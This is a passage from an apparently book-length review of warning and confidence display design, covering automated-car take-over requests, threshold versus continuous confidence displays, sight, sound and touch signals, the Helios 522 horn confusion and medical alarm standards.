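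The drivers in Manchon's study, by contrast, did not clearly lose trust when their cockpit light was inaccurate. The difference may arise because drivers who must use a display to decide whether to take over have more reason to notice its errors, but a study of 20 people is too small to confirm this.

A car can also notify the driver only when its confidence falls. Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues (2016), in *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, had 34 volunteers take a 32-minute motorway drive in a moving simulator. On 16 stretches, the car might lose track of its lane. A notice meant that the driver should be especially vigilant because the car was more likely to need help. It was not a request to take over.

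Researchers varied how often a real failure followed a notice, whether the car drifted towards busy traffic or a wide shoulder, and whether the driver could see why it was drifting. Drivers were least likely to take over before a drift began when many notices were false alarms and they could not see the cause of the drift. Some of these drivers also reacted later. Fewer drivers reacted late when every notice was followed by a real need to take over.

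Tijerina and colleagues discuss these results as a cry-wolf effect. But a notice of reduced confidence, unlike an alarm, can be accurate even when no failure follows. If the car has a 30 per cent chance of losing the lane on each of 16 stretches, a driver should expect about five failures and 11 uneventful stretches. The notices on those 11 stretches are accurate, but to the driver they look like false alarms. Taking over less often may be a reasonable response to many uneventful notices, but reacting late once the car is drifting is not.

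The condition in which a failure followed every notice was also probably easier than real driving. A car that could detect it was about to fail could simply prompt the driver to take over. The 34 participants were split across eight combinations of conditions, about four drivers in each, so the result for any one combination is tentative.

### Continuous figures and thresholds

A continuous display shows the system's confidence as it rises and falls, while a threshold display changes only when confidence crosses a set level. A continuous display gives more information, but a simpler display can provide much of the same benefit.

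Suppose an aid handles 100 cases of each of three kinds and is right on 95, 70 and 50 per cent of them respectively. Its user, deciding alone, is right on 65 per cent of each kind. Following the aid on every case gives 215 right answers. If a display marks cases below 80 per cent as "low", the user follows the aid on the first kind and decides the other two alone, which gives 95 + 65 + 65 = 225. If the display shows the exact percentages, the user also follows the aid on the second kind and gets 95 + 70 + 65 = 230. Compared with always following the aid, the simple display therefore adds 10 right answers and the exact one adds 15.

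The best threshold for switching from the aid to one's own judgement depends on how accurate the user is. Someone who is right 65 per cent of the time should switch when the aid's accuracy falls below 65 per cent, while an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time should switch when it falls below 90 per cent. A display that shows a continuous figure can serve both users, but a designer who sets a single threshold has to guess who will use the aid.

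The labels "high" and "low" also depend on a threshold that they don't show. Fregosi and colleagues note that researchers in one study treated 75 per cent as high confidence, while those in another treated it as medium. Tatasciore's team avoided this problem by teaching students the percentage behind each label. Without such training, people have to guess what a label means, and two people may guess differently.

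The case for thresholds is stronger in driving, because an engineer can calculate in advance when the driver should take over, and a driver can't do that on the road. Tijerina and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as a policy decision about the harms and benefits of keeping the automation on. If an unhandled failure would do 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary takeover, the driver should take over whenever the chance of such a failure exceeds 0.1 per cent. A display of 99.8 per cent confidence would then mean that the driver should take over, though most people would probably find the figure reassuring.

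A continuously displayed percentage also needs a stated time period. A car that is 99.9 per cent likely to keep its lane for the next minute has only a 94 per cent chance of doing so for an hour, if each minute is independent. An aid that gives one recommendation at a time does not need a stated period because its figure refers to that recommendation.

The other trade-off concerns attention. A driver reading a message will miss a gradual change on the dashboard, whereas a notice with a sound can interrupt them. But if confidence hovers around the threshold, the notice may come and go so often that drivers start to ignore it. It would flicker less if it appeared when confidence fell below one level and disappeared only when confidence rose above a higher one.

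A continuous display helped drivers in Seppelt and Lee's experiment with adaptive cruise control. It showed the physical situation rather than a probability, so drivers could compare it with the road.

A display can also attach uncertainty to a particular object. A team including Heiko Wersing, of the Honda Research Institute, built a vibrating display that indicated where and when something was happening around the car, and how uncertain its location was. They degraded the car's sensor signal in some simulated drives and the driver's view in others. Drivers performed better when the vibrations included uncertain information than with a more conservative version. A vague indication of a car on the left can help when the driver's own view is poor. This is the same condition as before with the roles reversed, because the machine is now the better option.

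A display could combine a continuous indicator for drivers who are watching with a warning for those who are not, which would sound when confidence fell below a threshold. Both would have to use the same estimate of confidence. Otherwise the driver might hear a warning while the indicator still showed high confidence, and would have to work out which to believe.

### Felt trust and actual decisions

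People can like a confidence display that doesn't help them. The drivers in Tijerina's study judged the notices useful and acceptable in every condition, including those in which some drivers reacted late, so acceptance ratings alone would not have revealed the problem.

Fregosi's participants rated how useful the AI was for each puzzle from 1 to 4. Their average rating was 2.48 when the AI showed high confidence and 1.87 when it showed low confidence. Whether its confidence matched the outcome made much less difference, with averages of 2.21 for matching puzzles and 2.09 for mismatched ones. Participants seem to have valued the appearance of certainty more than its accuracy, which they had little way to check.

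In Tatasciore's experiment, labels did not reliably change overall trust or accuracy. Average trust was 2.57 out of 5 with labels and 2.44 without. The full explanation raised accuracy, and it raised average trust from 2.41 to 2.60. But students became more willing to accept correct advice without becoming better at rejecting wrong advice, so the higher trust score is not evidence that they had learned when the software would fail.

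McGuirl and Sarter's pilots made better decisions, which would have been a real benefit even if they had trusted the aid no more than before. Lee and Pitts found improvements in both takeover decisions and trust. Neither kind of result can replace the other, because a display may need to lower trust in some cases and raise it in others, which can leave average trust unchanged.

Experimenters could measure those changes by asking users to estimate the system's accuracy separately for "high" and "low" cases. For the aid in the worked example, the correct answers are 95 and 50 percent. A user who answers 80 percent for both has learned nothing from the display.

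## Choosing sight, sound, touch or speech

A driver can respond to a drop in the car's confidence only after noticing the signal. A missed warning falsely reassures the driver, because the absence of a signal usually means that nothing is wrong. Whether drivers notice a signal depends partly on which sense it reaches and what else is occupying that sense. Someone watching the road may notice a dashboard icon, but someone reading a phone will probably miss it. Both will hear a chime unless the music is loud.

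### What each sense carries

Sight carries the most detail. Text, maps and graphs also stay on display, so people can compare them and check them again later. But people have to look in the right place. The warning letters on the Royal Majesty's receiver, for example, were out of the watch officer's usual view. Glare, smoke or darkness can also hide a visual signal. *Multimodal pilot cueing for 360° situation awareness* explains that visual displays in cockpits show only part of the space around the aircraft, because they have a narrow field of view or show the scene from outside the pilot's viewpoint.

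Sound reaches people whichever way they are facing, and a designer can make it more urgent by making it louder, higher or faster. With several speakers or headphones, it can also convey the direction, distance and movement of something behind the listener. Its main weakness is that it doesn't last. The Royal Majesty's receiver didn't repeat its chirp, so anyone out of the room at the time would have missed it. Louder noise at a similar pitch can mask a tone. Sound also reaches everyone nearby, including people it doesn't concern.

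Speech can name both the problem and the remedy without requiring anyone to look at a screen, but it is slow. At 150 words a minute, a 15-word explanation takes six seconds, and a car at 100 km/h travels 167 metres in that time. Listeners also have to know the language, remember what they heard, and separate it from any nearby conversation.

Vibrations get people's attention, but people are poor at telling similar ones apart. *The Role of Tactile Cueing in Multimodal Displays* (Wenzel and Godfroy-Cooper, 2021) reviewed touch signals for NASA, which is interested in signals for astronauts in bulky suits. A vibration is private and doesn't add to the noise in a room. But people notice a change in its frequency only when the change is roughly 30 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for a sound. Researchers have estimated that people can tell apart about seven frequencies on the forearm and only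 three to five on a finger. A stronger vibration also feels faster, so users would confuse the two signals if a designer used strength for distance and frequency for urgency.

According to Elliott, Mortimer and Skinner's *Tactile Displays for Soldier Systems*, soldiers use vibrating displays to communicate silently while keeping their hands on their weapons and their eyes on their surroundings. However, the device has to stay in contact with the body, and other sensations can hide its signal. Lu (2014), in *Tactile and Crossmodal Change Blindness and its Implications for Display Design*, studied how people miss a change in a signal when something else briefly interrupts it. With touch, pressing a button or turning a steering wheel can be enough to cause this, so a driver who is steering may miss a change in a signal sent through the wheel.

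Signals to different senses also differ in how narrowly they direct visual attention. In the experiments in *The Spatial Resolution of Crossmodal Attention*, a visual cue focused visual attention on an area about half as wide as a vibration did and about a quarter as wide as a sound did. A visual marker is therefore best for picking out one pedestrian in a group. A sound or vibration can still prompt a driver to look left without being positioned very exactly.

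### Multiple resource theory

Christopher Wickens, whose work on alarms produced the 70 per cent rule, also developed multiple resource theory. It holds that people have several limited pools of mental resources, and that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same pool. The theory divides these resources by sense, originally sight and hearing, and by whether information is verbal, such as words, or spatial, such as positions and directions. It also separates perceiving and thinking from responding, so reading interferes less with speaking a reply than with listening. Wickens later added a division within vision, between the detailed sight used for reading and the wider sight that helps drivers stay in a lane.

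Suppose a driver is reading an article on a phone while the car drives itself. Reading is visual and verbal, so the theory predicts that some warnings will interfere with it more than others.

| Warning | Uses the same sense as reading? | Also verbal? | Overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written message | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Arrow on the dashboard | Yes | No | 1 |
| Spoken message | No | Yes | 1 |
| Chime | No | No | 0 |
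| Vibrating seat | No | No | 0 |

If the driver were on a phone call instead, the spoken message would overlap with the call in two ways, and the arrow in none. Counting overlaps is only a rough guide, because the theory also accounts for how demanding each task is. A one-second chime needs so little attention that it might hardly interfere with anything.

Experiments on interruptions give the theory considerable support. In a simulated air traffic control task, people made the most errors when the interrupting task was also visual, and auditory interruptions interfered least. In another experiment, 62 people followed a moving target on a screen while responding to icons or tones, and the icons disrupted their tracking more.

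Eyes can point at only one place at a time, so a driver has to look away from the road to see an icon. Sound would have an advantage for that reason alone, so neither result proves that the mind has separate pools. Which explanation is right matters to a designer mainly when a visual signal can appear right where the person is already looking, because then the person hardly has to look away.

Wickens built multiple resource theory around sight and hearing, and researchers have since tried to extend it to touch. *Multi-modal Interruptions on Primary Task* describes an experiment by Scerra and Brill in which people counted vibrations while doing a second task that used sight, hearing or touch. The results supported treating touch as a separate resource.

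Not every application of the theory has clearly helped. *Investigation of Multiple Resource Theory Design Principles on Robot Teleoperation* tested moving some information from sight to sound for 11 people, mostly emergency workers, who were using a robot to clear threats. Neither performance nor workload changed reliably, but the sample was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

A more serious problem is that sound can take attention away from a visual task. Fifteen flight instructors in a simulator received air traffic control instructions as text, as synthetic speech, or as both, while they flew and looked out for other aircraft. Text led to the most accurate readbacks and disrupted flying and watching for traffic the least, although the theory would favour speech because the pilots' eyes were busy. Speech alone disrupted both tasks the most, partly because it affected where the pilots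 looked. A pilot who has to write down a long spoken instruction before forgetting it must look away from the window to do so.

### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, often as an effect size called g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. If g is 0.38, the average person in the better group did better than about 65 per cent of the other group. If g is 0.84, the figure is about 80 per cent.

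Jennifer Burke and colleagues combined 43 studies in 2006 to test whether adding sound or touch to a visual display improves performance. Both made people faster and raised performance scores, but neither reduced error rates. Touch helped most under high workload (effect size 0.84) and with several tasks (0.77), while sound helped most with a single task (0.87) and under normal workload (0.71). A related analysis of visual displays with and without touch found an overall benefit of only 0.38 from touch, so the larger figures apply to favourable conditions.

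The results for touch fit multiple resource theory, which predicts that a second sense should help most when the first is overloaded. The results for sound do not fit the theory, but the studies of sound and touch used different tasks, which may explain the difference.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Vibrotactile and Visual Information Displays for Improving Task Performance*, Prewett, Elliott and colleagues (2012) combined 45 studies and found that vibrations improved performance when designers added them to a task or to existing visual signals. Vibrations were also effective replacements for visual alerts, but not for visual direction cues, probably because an arrow on a screen can be much more exact than a vibration on the torso.

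In 2011 Wickens and colleagues combined 29 studies of simulated vehicle control in which people had to deal with a new message while continuing a visual task. People handled the interrupting task better when it came through sound than through sight, but their control of the vehicle generally did not improve. The theory usually predicts a broader benefit, in which using another sense should protect both tasks.

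In 2013, Lu, Wickens and others published three meta-analyses covering 68 studies. People responded more accurately to vibrations than to sounds when the signals were simple, but the reverse was true when they were complex. They also responded faster to vibrations when the message was not urgent. According to *Effect of Redundant Haptic Information on Task Performance* (Moon, Baek and Seo, 2016), the findings on touch showed that people doing visual work did better when the interrupting task was tactile than when it was visual.

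*When to use vibrotactile displays?* (2022), a newer set of five meta-analyses, had largely similar results. Touch was better than sight for alerts and for people also doing a visual task. There was little evidence of an overall difference between touch and sound. The benefit of adding touch to a display that already used another sense depended on the kind of information and what else people were doing.

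Individual experiments sometimes show bigger differences. Savick and others at the US Army Research Laboratory had robots call for help through a visual signal, a sound from a particular direction, or a vibration. People responded fastest to the vibration and rated their workload lowest with it. They responded no faster to the sound than to the visual signal, and rated their workload highest with the sound.

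Researchers rarely check beforehand that the signals they compare are equally easy to detect. If an experiment compares a strong vibration with a small icon, the vibration will win, but a larger icon might also beat the small one. The meta-analyses can't correct for this if most of their studies share the problem. They best support the modest claim that a simple alert should not depend on sight alone when someone's eyes are busy. They are much less useful for choosing between a chime and a vibration.

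### The chance of missing both signals

One way to avoid that choice is to use both. Suppose a driver misses a warning light 20 per cent of the time and a warning tone 10 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, the driver will miss both

0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

or 2 per cent of the time. Adding the light to the tone therefore cuts missed warnings from 10 in 100 to 2.

The gain from pairing a light with a tone shrinks quickly if the same thing causes the driver to miss both. Suppose the driver misses the light in 200 of 1,000 warnings and the tone in 100. In 80 of the 1,000, the driver is dozing and misses both. In the other 920, the driver misses the light 120 times and the tone 20 times. If those misses are independent, both will happen about 3 times. The driver then misses 83 warnings in total, or 8.3 per cent, which is only slightly better than the 10 per cent missed with the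 tone alone. A vibrating seat strong enough to wake the driver would help more than another light.

People who are awake may also miss the signals to both senses because they are concentrating on something else. *Attentional Resource Allocation in Visuotactile Processing Depends on the Task* tested this with 12 people who had to detect cues, in some trials while also doing a visual search. They detected more cues when they could see and feel them than when they could only feel them, but not reliably more than when they could only see them. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. Still, using two senses is sometimes no better than using the better one alone.

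Signals can also interfere with each other. *Vision dominates audition in adults but not children*, by Hirst, Cragg and Allen, reviews experiments on the Colavita effect, in which people asked to report each light and sound report only the light when both arrive together. This does no harm if the light and sound give the same warning, but it is a problem if the sound carries information that the light does not.

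Using two senses can also speed up responses, because people can react to whichever signal they notice first. Suppose someone is equally likely to notice a light after 0.4 or 0.8 seconds, and the same is true of a tone. Each takes 0.6 seconds to notice on average. If the two delays are independent, both will be slow only a quarter of the time, so the average falls to 0.5 seconds even if the brain doesn't combine the signals. In some experiments, including one with smartphone signals, people responded faster than this kind of calculation allows, which suggests that the brain was combining the signals.

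All of these benefits concern noticing a warning. If one faulty sensor triggers both the light and the tone, the second signal only makes the driver more likely to notice a false alarm.

### The two-senses rule in aviation

US aviation law requires the most important alerts on large aeroplanes to reach the crew through more than one sense. Section 25.1322 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations divides alerts by urgency. A warning is for conditions that the crew must know about and respond to immediately. A caution also requires immediate awareness, but the response can come later. An advisory requires awareness and may require a later response.

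Warnings and cautions, but not advisories, must get the crew's attention through at least two of hearing, sight and touch. The crew must be able to acknowledge and silence each attention-getting signal unless it has to be continuous. Designers must also minimise false and nuisance alerts.

The rule sensibly reserves the most intrusive signals for conditions that need immediate attention. But it requires only that an alert get the crew's attention in two ways, so a chime and a flashing light can satisfy it even if only the text on a screen explains what has failed. The rule also can't ensure that a crew will believe an alert or know what to do, and the pilots of flight 447 never mentioned their spoken stall warning.

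### Duplicating a message or splitting it

Designers can use two senses to duplicate a message, as when a voice and a screen both tell a driver to brake, or to split it, as when a chime means "something is wrong" and a screen shows what is wrong. If a driver's misses of the light and tone above are independent, a duplicated message gets through 98 per cent of the time. A split message, where the driver needs both halves, gets through 0.80 × 0.90 = 72 per cent of the time, which is less often than with either signal alone.

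Splitting a message between two signals works better when the first leads people to the second and the second stays available. Moon and colleagues cite an experiment by Hopp and others, in which 61 people monitored aircraft while also handling interrupting tasks. Some participants felt a vibration that signalled that a task was waiting and where it was, while the rest had to remember to check. Those who got vibrations handled more of the interrupting tasks and responded faster, with no difference in errors. Because the other group had no cue at all, the experiment shows the value of a prompt more than the value of touch.

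The first signal can also help people decide whether to interrupt what they are doing. Hameed, Ferris and colleagues, in *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues*, gave 30 people vibrations or lights at the edge of their vision that indicated what kind of task was waiting, how important it was and how long it would take. In the air traffic control experiment, advance information about an interruption helped people decide when to deal with it. But these cues carry a lot of information for a sense that can distinguish only a few levels, and people have to learn the code first.

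Duplicating information through touch can help people keep track of a task after an interruption. Moon and colleagues showed 21 students a series of cards and asked whether each one matched the card two places earlier. As each card appeared, a mechanical device pushed back or vibrated against the student's hand. In one condition, a given card always came with the same sensation, and in the other, the sensation was arbitrary. Students were more accurate with consistent sensations and lost less accuracy after interruptions. However, the arbitrary sensations may have confused them, and the study had no condition without touch to show whether the consistent sensations helped or the arbitrary ones did harm.

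In Wickens's 2011 analysis, presenting a message in both speech and text made people's communications more accurate but slowed their responses, perhaps because they read the text after hearing it. Using both also helped with alerts and with locating things. The added accuracy justifies the extra seconds for a controller's instruction to change altitude, but not for an order to brake.

### Requests to take over driving

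A take-over request is a signal from an automated car that the driver must resume control. It is hard to design well because the driver may be reading, talking or watching a film and may have only a few seconds to respond.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of take-over times. Drivers took over sooner after a request that used sound or vibration than after a purely visual request or none. They were also faster when the situation was more urgent, when they were not holding a device, when they were not doing a visual task, and when they had already been through a take-over in the same experiment. The last result suggests that many laboratory studies underestimate how long a driver would take to respond to a first request after months of uneventful driving.

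Multiple resource theory predicts that a sound should work less well for a driver on the phone, and a light less well for one who is reading. Petermeijer, Doubek and de Winter tested this in 2017 with 101 drivers, who read, made a phone call or watched a video. Drivers responded faster to sounds and vibrations than to visual requests, but the best kind of request did not depend on what they were doing, and sounds still worked during phone calls. An alarm may be too short and simple to interfere much with a conversation, in which case the theory would still apply to longer spoken requests.

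In a second experiment that year, Petermeijer and other colleagues had 24 drivers respond to sounds, seat vibrations, or both when a stationary vehicle blocked the lane. Drivers touched the wheel sooner with both signals than with vibration alone, but they did not brake or change lanes measurably sooner. This is a reason to be cautious about reaction times in general, since a driver can grab the wheel quickly and still need time to work out what is happening.

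Some of these requests came only from the left or right of the seat. The researchers had not told drivers what this meant, and almost all of them overtook on the left whichever side the signal came from. Most said afterwards that they had not realised that some signals had a direction. The alert had got through and the direction had not, which is the usual risk with a split message. A designer who wants drivers to steer a particular way has to teach them the code or use a clearer signal. (How people learn what signals mean is a subject of its own.)

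Spoken requests can explain why a take-over is needed. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, had 30 drivers use two spoken assistants in a simulator. One told drivers what was about to happen and why, while the other told them what was about to happen but gave the reason only if they asked. What the assistants said was entirely accurate for half the drivers and 67 per cent accurate for the other half.

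Drivers thought the assistant was more natural and responded faster when it waited to be asked. Those with accurate assistants took over sooner whether or not the assistant waited, but they followed more of the take-over requests only when it did. So the accuracy and length of speech matter, as well as the choice to use it.

These studies support using a short sound and a vibration together, followed by a brief explanation on a screen or in speech. The sound and vibration both signal the request to take the wheel because the driver must not miss it. The explanation can come a little later because a driver who misses it still knows what to do.

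### When another signal does harm

A loud, sudden sound can startle people into acting before they understand the problem. Several sounds at once can mask each other or use up the attention people need to respond. Taylor and colleagues describe a driving study by Mourant and others in which longer spoken messages cancelled the benefit of a highly reliable collision avoidance system.

Whether a vibration distracts people seems to depend on its timing and on what they are doing. *It's All in the Timing* (2020) tested irrelevant vibrations during tasks that themselves used vibration. With a delay of about one second, the irrelevant vibrations did not affect performance overall, and people improved with repeated exposure. Designers should therefore leave a gap between vibrations, since people may miss the meaning of both signals if a phone and a car seat buzz together.

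The evidence that vibrations disrupt unrelated thinking is weaker. An earlier experiment suggested that irrelevant vibrations impair short-term memory, but researchers who repeated it in 2026 found no such effect, even after varying the vibrations' timing, strength and position. They concluded that the original result may have been a false positive. Together, these results fit multiple resource theory fairly well, because a vibration competes most with other vibrations.

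Annoyance is a bigger problem than distraction for alarms that are usually false. If all 590 bearing alarms sounded an intrusive horn, somebody would soon be tempted to disconnect it. A graded version could keep the horn for the 182 urgent alarms and use a light for the rest. But 12 of the 95 faults the alarm detects would then produce only a light, which is acceptable if somebody checks the light regularly and a short delay does no damage.

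*Teaching Cars How to Speak Human* (Wesseling, 2025), a doctoral thesis on external displays for automated cars, makes a similar proposal for signals to people on the street. In clear situations, the display would stay off and people would rely on the car's ordinary cues. In ambiguous situations, it would show a familiar symbol, such as a traffic sign, and in urgent ones it would add sound. Limiting sound to urgent situations would avoid having many cars beeping at once. But pedestrians could not tell whether an unlit display meant that the car had classified the situation as clear or had failed to detect them.

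### Matching the signal to the task

The table gives a starting point for each kind of task. Where experiments have not compared the options directly, the choice is based on the physical limits of each sense.

| Condition | Best choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The person can look, and needs detail | Text or a diagram that stays visible | Sight carries the most detail, and people can check it again |
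| Eyes are busy and the message is simple | Tone or vibration | Both work better than a visual alert |
| Eyes are busy and the message is complex but short | Speech or distinct sounds | People interpret complex signals more accurately by ear than by touch |
| A long instruction must be exact | Text, with speech if a slower response is acceptable | Pilots read back text most accurately |
| The place is noisy, or the signal must be private | Vibration on the body | Noise does not mask it, and other people do not hear it |
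| The person may not be touching the device | Sound | Vibration needs contact |
| One of several nearby objects needs attention | Visual marker on or beside the object | Visual cues focus attention most narrowly |
| Something is happening out of view | Sound from that direction, or a vibration whose meaning people have learned | Both can reach someone who is looking elsewhere |
| Missing the signal would be dangerous | Two senses, at least one of them not sight | People seldom miss both unless the misses share a cause |
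| A driver must take over from the car | Sound and vibration, then a brief reason | Drivers respond sooner than to a visual request |
| Alerts are frequent and can wait | A quiet visual signal that stays on | It interrupts less, and people can check it later |

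## Keeping each signal's meaning the same

A vibration on the left of a driver's seat could mean "look left", "steer left" or "keep away from the left". Any of these would work if drivers learned it and every car used it. With practice, people can respond to a signal without working out what it means, but only if the meaning stays the same.

### Practice with fixed and changing roles

Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, studied how practice changes the way people search. In the basic experiment, participants memorised one to four characters. They then saw 20 brief displays in quick succession, each with one to four characters, and reported whether any memorised character had appeared.

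In one condition, a character that was a target on one trial was never a distractor on another. For example, participants always looked for digits among consonants. In the other condition, a character could switch roles, so a J might be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next.

With fixed roles, people did almost equally well no matter how many characters they had to remember and check. They detected about 92 per cent of targets when they had to remember four characters and check two in each display, although each display lasted only 120 milliseconds. When roles changed, performance dropped sharply as the number of characters grew, and even the easiest version was harder than every version with fixed roles.

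Reaction times to single displays followed the same pattern. Shiffrin and Schneider explain the slower search as a series of comparisons in which people check one memorised character against everything in the display, then move on to the next, stopping when they find a match. Four memorised characters and two displayed ones require up to 8 comparisons, and four of each require up to 16. If each comparison took 40 milliseconds, the longest search would grow from 320 to 640 milliseconds. With fixed roles, the number of characters made almost no difference to reaction time, because practised targets attracted attention by themselves.

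The result might have been due to digits and consonants being familiar categories, so Shiffrin and Schneider trained four new people using only consonants, with targets from one half of the alphabet and distractors from the other. Over 1,500 trials, the share of targets they detected rose from just over 50 per cent to about 90 per cent, and their average reaction time fell from about 770 to 670 milliseconds. After about 600 trials, they gradually stopped noticing any need to rehearse the memorised letters.

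After 2,100 trials, the researchers swapped the targets and distractors and told the participants they had done so. The earlier practice now hindered the participants, and detection fell well below its level at the start of training. They needed about 2,100 trials to return to 90 per cent, compared with about 900 to reach it the first time.

These learning rates come from four people searching for letters over thousands of trials, so they don't apply to a pilot who hears a particular alarm a few times in a career. The reversal does suggest, though, that giving a familiar signal a new meaning can be worse than introducing an unfamiliar one.

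### One horn for two faults: Helios 522

On 14 August 2005, a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios left Larnaca for Athens and Prague with 121 people on board. According to the *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006) by Greece's accident investigation board, AAIASB, an engineer had checked the cabin for leaks during the night and probably left the pressurisation selector on manual. In that position, the valve that lets air out of the cabin did not adjust automatically, so the cabin pressure dropped as the aircraft climbed.

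The pilots had several chances to notice the selector before and just after take-off. A light showed the word MANUAL, but it was green, a colour that doesn't usually suggest a problem. A checklist also required the pilots to confirm that the pressurisation panel was "set". That word stood for eight actions, but many pilots told the investigators informally that they checked only the two altitude settings, so when they answered "set" they were confirming only part of what the word was supposed to cover.

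A horn began to sound intermittently at 12,040 feet, about five and a half minutes after take-off. It meant that the cabin pressure had fallen to the level normally found at 10,000 feet. The pilots should have put on their oxygen masks immediately and stopped climbing.

On the ground, the same horn means that the crew has not set up the aircraft correctly for take-off, and the pilot should pull back the throttles. The Helios crew pulled back the throttles about 20 seconds after the horn started, but soon re-engaged the automatic throttle and kept climbing. According to the airline's dispatcher, the captain then radioed to report a take-off configuration warning.

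That interpretation made no sense in flight, because the take-off warning works only on the ground. But AAIASB points out that pilots generally hear the horn only in connection with take-off, including when captains test it by briefly advancing the throttles. Most will never hear it sound for a cabin pressure problem. The investigators think the stress of a sudden, loud horn may have triggered the response the pilots associated with it most strongly.

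A second signal, the Master Caution light, also had more than one possible cause. It directs pilots to check another panel for a fault. It came on either because the equipment cooling system was short of air or because the passengers' oxygen masks had dropped. The crew did not cancel it for 53 seconds, so the second event could not trigger it again. By then the captain was concerned with the cooling fans. When an engineer asked by radio whether the pressurisation was on automatic, the captain asked where to find the fans' circuit breakers.

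Radio contact ended less than eight minutes after the horn began. Lack of oxygen incapacitated the pilots, and the autopilot flew on until the fuel ran out. The aircraft crashed near Athens, killing everyone on board.

The cockpit recorder kept only the last 30 minutes of sound, so the investigators had to infer the misunderstanding from the crew's actions and the dispatcher's account. They could not entirely rule out that the captain, who was not a native English speaker, understood the warning but used the wrong name for it. They also listed the missed checks, the airline's poor safety management and weak government oversight as causes.

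Other crews had made the same mistake, though. In December 2004, NASA's incident reporting office sent Boeing a report from a pilot whose crew had confused the two warnings. The pilot thought that if the first officer had not remembered the horn's other meaning, the crew might have kept looking for the wrong fault until they passed out. Boeing had prepared a training manual section on the difference but scheduled it for October 2005, two months after the crash.

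An aircraft horn had three meanings, depending on its rhythm and on whether the aircraft was flying. In 2006 US regulators ordered airlines to add clearer instructions to the flight manual.

| Horn | Where | Meaning | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent | On the ground | Wrong set-up for take-off | Correct the set-up |
| Intermittent | In flight | Cabin pressure too low | Put on oxygen masks |
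| Steady | In flight | Wrong set-up for landing | Correct the set-up |

The new instructions did not end the confusion. EASA's *Boeing 737 Cabin Altitude Warning Confusion* (2009), a bulletin from Europe's aviation safety agency, reported several more incidents in which crews failed to recognise the horn, including one in which the crew first took it for a mobile phone.

Regulators then required a change to the aircraft itself. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Model 737-100, -200, -200C, -300, -400* (2011) gave airlines three years to fit older 737s with separate lights for cabin altitude and take-off configuration. The FAA estimated the cost at $4,438 per aircraft, although one airline argued it would be much higher. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; the Boeing Company* (2013) required two warning lights on certain newer models too. In May 2025, according to the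 UK's AAIB, the crew of a 737 approaching Edinburgh responded to a cabin altitude warning by putting on their masks and descending, but one good response isn't enough to tell how much the lights have helped.

Two faults can reasonably share a signal if both call for the same first action. A Master Caution light can cover many faults because the pilot should always start by looking at the panel. This works only if a new fault triggers the light again. The intermittent horn's two meanings called for different actions, one of them urgent.

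### Matching the sound to the urgency

People can also judge from a sound how quickly to act, even before they know what has gone wrong. Urgency mapping means matching how urgent a sound seems to how urgent the event is, for example by changing the sound's pitch, speed or timbre. *On the Role of Auditory Feedback in Robot-Assisted Movement Training after Stroke*, a review that also covers medical alarms, describes work by Sanderson and colleagues suggesting that such sounds convey urgency better than melodies that identify the equipment. It also cites a study by Edworthy and colleagues that tested urgency mapping and supported it.

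Urgency mapping works across a room only if every device uses the same scale. Suppose one manufacturer reserves its fastest, highest tone for a cardiac arrest, while another uses a similar tone for an empty fluid bag. Each device's alarms may be correctly ordered by urgency, but a nurse who hears both devices could go to the fluid bag first.

The scale also has to reflect how likely an alarm is to be true, because frequent false alarms can lead staff to ignore even the most urgent tone (the cry-wolf effect). A designer who ranks alarms only by how much harm the worst possible fault could cause may therefore give too many of them that tone.

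People can't tell from a sound's urgency which fault caused it. The crew of the Helios flight responded to the horn within seconds, but probably in the wrong way. The more urgent a sound is, the more important it is that people associate it with only one action.

### Medical alarms that were hard to tell apart

Hospitals buy equipment from many manufacturers, so they have good reason to want standard sounds. The 2006 and 2012 versions of IEC 60601-1-8, a voluntary international standard for medical alarms, specified short melodies for different problems, such as one for cardiovascular problems and another for oxygen problems. *Re-Sounding Alarms*, a review of alarm design, explains that tone sequences can inform staff who speak different languages without patients immediately understanding the message.

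In principle, this gave each melody the same meaning on every device that followed the standard. But Edworthy, Talbot and Martin (2025), in *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios*, report that earlier tests had found the melodies very difficult to learn and remember. All eight alarms had the same rhythm, three notes followed by two, and in practice the same timbre and pitch range, so listeners could tell them apart only by the tune. *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy* (2025) attributes the similarity partly to the limited technology of the time, but argues that the alarms were more alike than that technology required.

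Many devices used one general alarm for everything, and most alarms repeat after about a minute. A clinician who heard a second alarm therefore had to work out whether the first problem was continuing or a new one had begun.

The 2020 version of the standard recommends auditory icons, which are real or stylised sounds that suggest the problem. The ventilation alarm sounds like someone breathing in and out, the oxygen alarm is a bubbling sound, and the power failure alarm sounds like a power saw failing to start. Edworthy and colleagues cite research in which people recognised 80 per cent of the icons after hearing them once and 95 to 100 per cent after a few more exposures.

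In their own online experiment, 83 volunteers, mostly young women, learned three alarms. They heard either auditory icons or three variants of the old general alarm, and learned to identify them either by the names of problems or as "first", "second" and "third". They then identified alarms during three scenarios while watching a stream of letters for any that matched the letter two places earlier. The first scenario contained 12 alarms, and the scores below appear to be averages per scenario.

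| Alarms | Learned as | Correctly identified | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory icons | Problems | 10.5 | 3.0 seconds |
| Auditory icons | Order | 10.9 | 2.9 seconds |
| Tones | Problems | 9.5 | 3.4 seconds |
| Tones | Order | 9.7 | 3.8 seconds |

People recognised the icons more accurately and responded to them faster, without clearly doing worse on the letter task. Edworthy and colleagues say icons are easier to learn because they resemble what they stand for and because they differ more from one another. The second reason probably explains most of this result. The sound of breathing doesn't resemble the word "first", yet people who learned the icons in order did at least as well as those who learned the matching problems.

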